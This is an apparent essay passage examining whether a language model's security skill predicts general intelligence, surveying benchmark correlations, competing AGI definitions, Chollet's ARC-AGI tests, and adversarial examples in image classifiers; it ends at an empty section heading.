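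Researchers also disagree about how many common abilities there are. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* finds that two factors capture most of its table of scores, while *One Capability or Many?* mentions a study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight. That study chose its factors partly by a rule that accepts any factor explaining more of the variation in scores than an average test does, which tends to accept too many. In Krakauer's analysis of six benchmarks, the rule would have accepted a second factor that was no larger than shuffled scores often produce.

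The choice of tests also matters, because benchmarks without creative tasks can't show whether creativity is separate from reasoning. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creative work in six areas and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. This factor remained after controlling for the models' reasoning ability, so creativity may be partly separate from it.

The argument about security skill depends less on the number of factors than on whether the correlations would hold for a different kind of system.

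### Adding a calculator and a chess program

Here are invented scores out of 100 for four language models, a calculator and a chess program.

| System | Arithmetic | Chess | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Language model B | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Language model C | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Language model D | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Calculator | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess program | 0 | 100 | 0 |

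Among the four language models, all three skills go together. With the other two machines included, the pattern falls apart.

| Pair of skills | Correlation, language models only | Correlation, all six systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and chess | 0.99 | −0.75 |
| Arithmetic and reading | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Chess and reading | 0.60 | −0.17 |

The language models haven't changed, so someone who knows that D is one can still infer from its arithmetic score that it probably plays chess better than A. But if all they know is that one of these six systems scored 100 at arithmetic, they should expect that system to be terrible at chess.

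The exact correlations depend on how many calculators the table includes, and there is no correct number. Including every machine in the world would not settle the matter, because pocket calculators would dominate the sample.

The published studies include only systems broad enough to take a wide range of written tests. A calculator is left out because it can't attempt a history exam, while even specialised language models can read the questions. The correlations therefore apply to these broad systems and can't show that skill at one task predicts skill at others in machines generally.

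A defender of the argument from performance could fairly reply that everyone knows Mythos Preview is a language model and not a calculator, so its skill at security work is a reason to expect it to be better than most language models at other things too. But the calculator objection is right that the performance alone doesn't support this prediction. The inference also relies on knowing what kind of system it is, just as a long cheese counter suggests plenty of shampoo in a supermarket but not in a specialist cheese shop.

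### What security skill predicts

Language models vary in the range of tasks they can do well, since a company can train one mainly for a single kind of work. How well Mythos Preview's security skill predicts its other abilities therefore depends partly on how it acquired that skill.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for security and that the skill came from general improvements. If so, this is a case of transfer, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do better at another, and the model's skill at security would reflect a broader ability.

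*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Cyberattacks suit this method because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. The post also notes that the model improved enormously at security, substantially at coding and less at most other things, as would be expected from targeted training. The writer calls the post highly speculative and says they have no inside information.

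Carlini and colleagues are in a far better position to know. Their word "explicitly" leaves some room for indirect training, since ordinary training in debugging is fairly close to looking for vulnerabilities. But uneven gains aren't much of a reason to doubt them, because a modest general improvement can produce a huge jump on a long task. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 36%. On a test made of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score from 80% to 95%.

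Even the sceptical account involves some transfer between closely related skills. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* assumes that the model needed its existing coding skills to get its first successes at attacking software, and that without those successes reinforcement learning would have had nothing to strengthen.

Mathematics is a better check because it is further from security work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model, led FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level problems. It scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. Epoch AI had just corrected errors in 42% of the original problems, which raised models' scores but barely changed their ranking. In April, someone could have correctly predicted from the security results alone that Anthropic's next models would be excellent at mathematics.

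The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had built a very elaborate security tool. It is less helpful in deciding between a deep world and a contingent one. Claude models had been relatively weak at very hard mathematics in Epoch AI's earlier data. Their rapid improvement could mean that a general ability had grown, as in a deep world, or that Anthropic had decided to spend more on mathematics, as in a contingent one. Outsiders can't tell which from the scores.

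Small models trained specifically for security are at the other extreme. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM models with between 4 billion and 20 billion parameters. In one test, a model reads the record of a known vulnerability and names the type of weakness behind it. The largest CyberPal model got 87% right and beat every large model in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's security model Sec-Gemini. The smallest got 81%, slightly ahead of a general model with 30 times as many parameters.

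Most of that came from the special training. The smallest CyberPal scored 31 points higher than the nearest general model, which has the same number of parameters and got only 50% on the same test. That gain predicted almost nothing about results on a broader set of 2,000 security questions, where the special training raised the score only from 87.4% to 87.8%, and the largest CyberPal did slightly worse than the general model it was built from.

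These results don't show that a small model can do what Mythos Preview does. Classifying a flaw that somebody has already found and described is much easier than finding one, and the large models in the comparison were well behind the leading ones of 2026. Levi and colleagues also tested CyberPal only on security, so their results don't show whether the training helped or harmed its other skills.

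Two language models can get similar marks on a security test for very different reasons. A score of 87% from a general model with no special preparation is a reason to expect good results in other subjects. CyberPal's special training would already explain the same score, so it would be no particular reason to expect CyberPal to be good at mathematics.

Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what each model was trained on. IBM describes CyberPal's training data in detail, but outsiders know much less about Anthropic's. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that can't have been in their training data, and checking whether the results follow the general component. But it admits that nobody outside the companies knows what would count as unusual for a model that may have been trained on almost anything.

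## What generality would require

The usual reply to the calculator objection is that a calculator is narrow and Mythos Preview is general. That reply depends on how general a system has to be. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The study checked the claim against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and only definitions based on task performance supported it. Better test results in 2026 have changed some of the verdicts, but people still disagree about what to measure.

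### Breadth and depth

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks say general intelligence requires breadth and depth. In Johnson's summary, breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly within them. The four authors don't require a machine to be perfect, to master everything or to work as people do. A calculator fails on breadth, and Daily Nous quotes them as saying that it lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations".

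They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

In February 2026 they held that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. AI systems have since made some progress towards the third, at least in mathematics. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

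Hardly anyone has an olympiad gold medal, so the expert level can't be a requirement for general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors use the tiers as evidence, and they point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have from language models. But weak evidence supports a stronger conclusion about a person, because human abilities tend to occur together in ways that a machine's may not.

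Some philosophers think generality requires more than breadth and depth. In the Daily Nous comments, Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must also apply knowledge from one area to another and form new goals when its situation changes. On goals, Chen and his co-authors reply that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question, but would still count as intelligent if its answers were right. This seems fair, since a person who never takes the initiative may still be very clever. But the reply doesn't address applying knowledge across areas, which is much closer to what most people mean by "general".

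Daniel Story noticed a different problem. The article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and later dismisses the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. But the definition was already biased towards humans, and moving a body takes a good deal of cognition. The word "almost" may allow for leaving out physical tasks, but it would then have to exclude everything from tying shoelaces to driving a car.

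*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind's earlier scheme for classifying artificial general intelligence (AGI), grades depth and breadth separately. Depth ranges from "emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general. Stockfish, a chess program, is superhuman and narrow. The leading language models of 2023 were general but only emerging, and no system had reached "Competent AGI".

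The scheme lists calculator software at level 0, "No AI". If performance alone decided the grade, the calculator would get the same grade as Stockfish, because nobody can beat it at arithmetic either. Morris and colleagues must therefore have excluded it for some other reason. The scheme also fits people awkwardly. A skilled translator is seldom also a skilled accountant, so hardly anyone would be competent across a wide range of tasks when compared with skilled adults in each.

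The research firm Forrester now classes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an early form of competent AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* Forrester's criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools, but it admits that the model's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. The AGI Society found the published evidence on the same model insufficient.

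### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores generality out of 100. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

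One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory. They gave each of their ten remaining areas a weight of 10%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
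| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A calculator would earn some of the marks for mathematics, perhaps a few for speed, and nothing else. The standard is a well-educated adult, so well-educated adults pass more or less by definition. But a blind professor would lose all ten marks for vision, though nobody would say she lacked general intelligence.

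GPT-5's zero for storing memories is more interesting. The model retained what it had learned in training but couldn't permanently add to it. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that can leave someone unable to form new memories, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. The comparison holds up quite well. A person who had never formed a lasting memory could not have become well educated, but the patient learned things before the illness, just as the model did in training.

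*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used these old scores in November 2026, although language models had by then become far better at reasoning about new problems. François Chollet considers that ability the most important on the list.

### Skill that money can buy

Chollet holds that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks. If he is right, outperforming most people at finding software flaws, chess or any other specific task does not demonstrate intelligence.

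He also explains why the argument is tempting. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and the general ability that let them learn chess would have let them learn many other things. We can therefore infer intelligence from a person's skill, but a machine may have acquired the same skill in a way that would be no use for anything else.

According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill either by building the necessary knowledge into the system, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying enough examples. He imagines a program that stores past situations with the right response to each, and treats any new situation like the most similar stored one. It can hardly generalise, but it could play any video game well, because a game can generate as many examples as needed.

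His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A slightly simplified version of his formula is

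$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

where:

- The **scope** is the set of tasks that we have chosen to care about, and $T$ is one of them.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that we place on reaching it.
- $C$ is a course of training that brings the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. Courses that fail add nothing, so an unreliable learner scores less.
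- $P_T$ stands for **priors**, the share of the solution that the learner already had at the start.
- $E_{T,C}$ is **experience**, the relevant and new information that the learner received during training. If a slow learner needs the same lesson five times, all five count.
- $GD_{T,C}$ is **generalisation difficulty**, the share of the solution that the learner can't get either from its starting state or from the simplest program that handles every training case correctly.

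The "solution" is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and Chollet measures the shares by program length.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is that only numbers above zero are true. If the next point, −0.1, is also true, that rule mislabels it. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet argues that handling new cases can take more than the simplest program that fits the earlier ones.

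A calculator scores zero under the formula because it starts with the whole solution to arithmetic, so its priors are 1 and there is nothing left to generalise. This is an attractive feature because it explains, without appealing to consciousness or meaning, why perfect sums earn no credit.

The mathematics is less sound than it looks because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it relies on the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language and which no program can compute exactly. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows how much the language can matter. Suppose a task's generalisation difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In another language, both lengths might be a million bits greater, which makes the difficulty 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1. The same task has gone from nearly trivial to almost as hard as possible. Gurevich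 still likes the idea of intelligence as efficient learning and thinks it doesn't depend on the formula.

Chen and his co-authors object to the idea itself. They say a chess master who took ten years to get there is as good a player as one who took a year. Chollet could agree, since being equally good at chess is what he means by equal skill. But if both masters had a month to learn Go, most people would bet on the one who learned chess in a year.

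### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, so he designed a test based on the same idea. The original ARC puzzles of 2019 look a little like the pattern puzzles in an IQ test. Each one shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to slide a shape until it touches something.

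Every puzzle in Chollet's test has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. He kept 200 puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The puzzles need no words or school knowledge, only ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth or soon after.

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small games instead and gives the player no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each game, ten people play for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. A machine's score on a level is

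$$\left(\frac{\text{human's actions}}{\text{machine's actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. If the person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%, so trying everything at random is nearly worthless.

People with no preparation solved all 135 games. The best AI model at launch scored 0.37%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and later scores have been far higher.

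| Test | Highest score by early December 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Verified score, listed in November |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% (Fields Model) | Private puzzles, no internet access |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between moves |

The figure for ARC-AGI-1 comes from AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, and the others come from Faisal. A year earlier, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was only 24.03%.

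Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the set-up. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% that way, 30 points lower than when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would also do badly, so the higher scores are probably a better guide to what the models can learn.

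Other kinds of help make a high score weaker evidence of generality. With software that people had written by hand for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. By Chollet's reasoning, the skill came from the people who wrote the software. He would allow general settings that are open to every user and forbid anything that contains knowledge of the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

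ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it met the human standard within these games. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the model's launch that people might one day see it as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize disagrees. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its organisers say that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the real world.

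Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game, which is another reason for caution. The score leaves out everything the model learned beforehand, which may include descriptions of thousands of puzzles and games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on a system with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. But adults have played plenty of games too, so the comparison with people is less uneven than it first seems.

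A system can also gain some skill at the grid puzzles by training on them alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training and testing it took a little over four hours on a single processor, and it solved about 76% of the public puzzles. A system that can do only grid puzzles therefore came close to much larger general models on a test of general intelligence, so the calculator objection applies here too. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the harder version distinguished better between the two kinds of system.

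### Abilities that go together

A system could have a great many abilities without being general in the psychologists' sense. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to the correlations between abilities, not their number. He thinks a claim to be approaching AGI should rest on evidence that a single component explains a growing share of the differences between models' scores. In his own small samples, that share may have been falling.

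This requirement is hard to apply to any particular machine, because a correlation can only be measured across a group. A single calculator has no correlations, and neither does a group of identical calculators, since their scores don't vary. People meet the requirement as a group, and so do language models, whose scores correlate even more strongly than people's. But a group of models that were all weak at every task would also meet it perfectly if each were slightly better than the last at everything.

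If a single capacity causes the correlations, an individual machine could have it or lack it, but the correlations alone don't show that such a capacity exists. Krakauer's requirement is therefore more useful for deciding what we can infer about one skill from another than for deciding whether Mythos Preview is general.

### A million flaws or one manual

Suppose two AI systems each find 80 of the 100 flaws hidden in unfamiliar programs. One learned by studying millions of labelled flaws. The other could already read code and learned the rest from a security manual. With invented numbers, the fraction in Chollet's formula might come out as follows.

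| How the system learned | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied millions of flaws | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Read a manual | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Read a manual after seeing most of the flaws in earlier training | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The value for experience can exceed 1 because the system that studied millions of flaws had to be taught many of its lessons more than once. Its examples also covered most of what was on the test, so it had little to generalise. On this task, the reader of the manual scores 20 times as high as that system, although the two are equally skilled.

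The last row is closer to a real language model's situation. If the manual reader's earlier training included most of the flaws, it already had nearly all of the solution, so its advantage disappears.

So the verdict depends on where the learning starts. Chollet describes the procedure that trains a game-playing network as the intelligent system, and the finished network as merely its product. By that reasoning, the credit for Mythos Preview's security skills would go to its training process, which used a vast number of examples. But someone can give the finished model a manual for software it has never encountered, and it may learn from it. In that case the model is the learner, and its training counts as priors.

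The other accounts lead to different conclusions about the pair. For Chen and his co-authors, the two systems have equal depth in this area, however long each took to learn, and both would need testing in other areas for breadth. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, finding flaws earns no marks directly because it isn't one of the ten abilities. But learning from a manual draws on reading, reasoning and perhaps memory, so the manual reader would probably score much higher overall. Under Krakauer's approach, we can't judge either system until we know which group of systems each belongs to and how skills correlate in that group.

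None of this matters to a company that only wants those 100 flaws found. If the next job involves a new kind of flaw, the manual reader is the better choice, because a manual will be available before a million examples are.

### Whether anyone is general

All these requirements take people as the model of generality, and some researchers deny that people are general. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Good runners tend to be above average at swimming and sit-ups too, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness. But such a factor wouldn't make the human body fit for every task. No athlete could cope on the surface of Venus, for example.

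Chollet thinks human minds are suited to some kinds of task more than others. People find it very hard to multiply ten-digit numbers mentally or to solve puzzles in four dimensions. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, which is useful for an animal that walks. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Chollet concludes that a system is general only over some chosen range of tasks, and he chooses the human range because it is the only one we can assess properly.

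The same question led to a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because there are problems they can't conceive of. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that brains and large AI models are roughly like Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He added that people evolved to hunt and gather and still invented chess.

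LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything in theory, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation. Treat a visual task as a yes-or-no question about a million nerve fibres, each of which is either on or off. There are

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

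such questions. By his estimate, about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains could answer at most 2 to that power of them, which is a vanishingly small fraction.

The arithmetic is right, but almost all of those questions have no pattern. Answering one requires storing a separate yes or no for every possible signal, much as Ned Block's table stores a reply for every conversation. No machine that fits in the universe could answer more than a vanishingly small fraction of them either. By this standard nothing could be general, and there is no obvious reason to want such generality.

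Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem, because an old home computer with enough memory and the right programs is also universal in Turing's sense. In the Daily Nous comments, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that a universal machine is usually much slower than the machine it copies, and that this could make it much less intelligent. Hassabis was talking about learning, which the home computer can't do until somebody writes the program. But that makes the standard how well and how quickly a system learns, which is close to Chollet's view.

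Chen and his co-authors mention the view that nobody has general intelligence and set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Easwaran thinks setting it aside is the crucial step in their argument. But that step matters little to the calculator objection, because a defender of Mythos Preview needs only to show that its range is far wider than a calculator's and comparable to a person's, whether or not either range is general.

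Comparing ranges still means deciding how much each task counts. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality as average performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task coming up. They like this definition because it needs no hidden property called intelligence. They also found that models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests poorly predicted which models users preferred. But their definition requires someone to choose $Q$, and no choice is neutral.

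GPT-5's overall score can depend heavily on how the ten abilities are weighted. It scores 100% if only reading and mathematics count, and 0% if only storing memories counts. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally, which gives 57%, but a blind person, a mathematician and an employer would each have reason to prefer different weights. *Turing cycles*, a reply to Chen and his co-authors, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

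Some comparisons don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no weighting can make GPT-4 more general. Weights matter when each side is better at something, as with people and current AI systems. A calculator is better than a good language model at long sums and very little else, so it could rank as more general only if nearly all the weight went to arithmetic.

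## What uneven ability shows

In 2026 a language model can find a security flaw that experts missed for decades and still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Descartes thought such unevenness proved that something has no mind.

### Descartes's inference

Just before he mentions the clock, Descartes remarks that the animals that outdo people at some things show no skill at all in many others. He concludes that they have no reason. His argument has six steps:

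1. Some animals do certain things better than any person.
2. If they did these things by reason, they would have more reason than any of us.
3. Anything with more reason than us would surpass us in everything, because reason can serve on every occasion.
4. These animals don't surpass us in everything.
5. So they don't do these things by reason.
6. So they have no reason, and their skill comes from the arrangement of their organs.

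Step 5 follows from the first four, but step 3 is false. Most tasks require more than reason, such as good eyesight, knowledge and practice, so someone can reason better than you and still do worse at many of them. Step 2 is doubtful for a similar reason. A chess champion beats nearly everyone at chess, at least partly by reasoning, and may be ordinary at law. If steps 2 and 3 held for people, she would have to either be the best lawyer in the world or play chess without reasoning, like a machine.

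Descartes could answer that the champion would at least be a passable lawyer after some study, whereas his animals are hopeless outside their specialities. On this version of the argument, reason guarantees basic competence at every task rather than excellence. That is much more plausible, and it is probably why the mugs bother people, who expect a model that really reasoned its way to the software flaw to be able to count to four.

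But the new version assumes that any task people find easy requires little besides reason. Counting mugs also requires vision, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that attempts to reproduce human vision in computers have shown how complex it is. People find seeing easy because their brains do the work without their noticing.

Step 6 is weak even if step 5 is true. An animal might do one thing by instinct and another by reason. Descartes himself described people this way, noting that they put out their hands without thinking when they fall.

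Hackaday's *Why LLMs Are Less Intelligent Than Crows* similarly concludes that language models are not intelligent "by any measure", because it finds that they fail at almost all the aspects of reasoning, knowledge and memory it covers. One of the failures it lists is adding two numbers, although GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. An argument from failures needs an up-to-date list, and even an accurate one wouldn't show that the models have no intelligence at all.

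### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for machines that are much better than people at some things and much worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that she counts current chatbots among them. She reserves "strict AGI" for a machine that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. To meet that standard, developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things, even after fixing all their faults. So a machine could go from worse than people in some respects to better in nearly all without ever resembling a person. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is close may be caught off guard.

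Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her, but they note that many autistic people object to the idea of savants because of the stereotype attached to it, and they use their own term, "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI system's is stranger than either, because dogs and octopuses, like us, have to find food and mates.

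They deny that a brilliant performance at one task establishes general intelligence, or that a bizarre failure at one task rules it out.

Both seem right as claims about proof. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel go too far when they also say that sceptics can't use failure on a small range of tasks even as *evidence* against general intelligence. They define general intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve, so every failure narrows that range. How much it narrows depends on what else requires the missing ability. Being unable to count steaming mugs rules out very little, while being unable to count anything rules out much of mathematics, cookery and accounting.

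If a machine's successes show intelligence and its failures show only that its intelligence is strange, no result could count against it, and Ned Block's lookup table would also qualify as a strange intelligence. A defender of strange intelligence therefore needs some independent reason to think that the failures come from an unfamiliar but competent way of doing the task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is a set of doctored photographs.

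### Pandas, gibbons and faint patterns

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to name what is in new ones. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes how researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People can't see any difference, but the classifier labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another case, a man wore glasses with a specially printed pattern, and a face-recognition system misidentified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

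A change too faint to see can have such a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier calculates its "gibbon" score by multiplying each of 150,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Someone who knows these weights raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.007 and lowers the rest by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.00007 to the score, but together they add 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. Real classifiers are more complicated, but Buckner explains that small changes can build up in them in a similar way.

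"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", the paper that presented the panda picture, concludes that such classifiers are a "Potemkin village" because they do well on ordinary photographs without having learned the concepts they seem to recognize. On this view, a system that calls an obvious panda a gibbon never learned what a panda is.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a different explanation. They call any measurable property of an image a feature. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. Let $y$ be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let $f(x)$ be the strength of some feature in image $x$, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to go with the right label:

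$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is also robust if it stays useful after an opponent makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Pointed ears and a faint texture spread over the whole image might be equally useful for telling cats from dogs. The ears are presumably a robust feature, since nobody can remove them without visibly altering the picture, but an opponent could reverse the texture without anyone noticing. Training doesn't favor the ears, because it rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label.

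To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered thousands of photographs slightly so that an existing classifier would mislabel them. For example, they might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog so that the classifier called it a cat, and then label it "cat", although a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new classifier only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

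| Training images | Correct on CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Correct on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% on the first set. The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in training had the label "cat", a classifier that relied on visible shapes would label ordinary dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier often labeled ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

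This is good evidence against the Potemkin view, since the classifier was detecting something that is correlated with cats, but it is much weaker evidence that the classifier knows what a cat is. Buckner points out that a feature can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact, as a lens flare is, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the faint patterns are real features. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that fooled classifiers are responding reasonably, by an alien process. "Consistently" would be safer than "reasonably", because the classifier's job was to name the animal and it misidentified a panda.

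### Optical illusions

People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that nobody concludes from our susceptibility to such illusions that we lack general intelligence, even though our mistakes might look silly to a creature that didn't make them.

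Researchers disagree about whether doctored images affect people too. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict how machines would label such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement between people and machines was weak, and that it fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for factors such as which answers people could choose from. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that even subtle alterations influence people's judgements. But the comparison with illusions doesn't require the same pictures to fool both people and machines, since an intelligence unlike ours would presumably be subject to different illusions.

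The comparison leaves out an important difference. Someone who suspects an illusion can measure the lines with a ruler, and will then trust the measurement even though the lines still look unequal. Buckner says that Zhou and Firestone think image classifiers lack the means to distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A plain classifier produces a label and has no way to check it. A language model can check its answer if it can enlarge part of the picture or write a program to measure it. We therefore learn more about such a model from whether it checks, and whether it then changes its answer, than from whether the picture fooled it at first.

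### Humanity's First Exam

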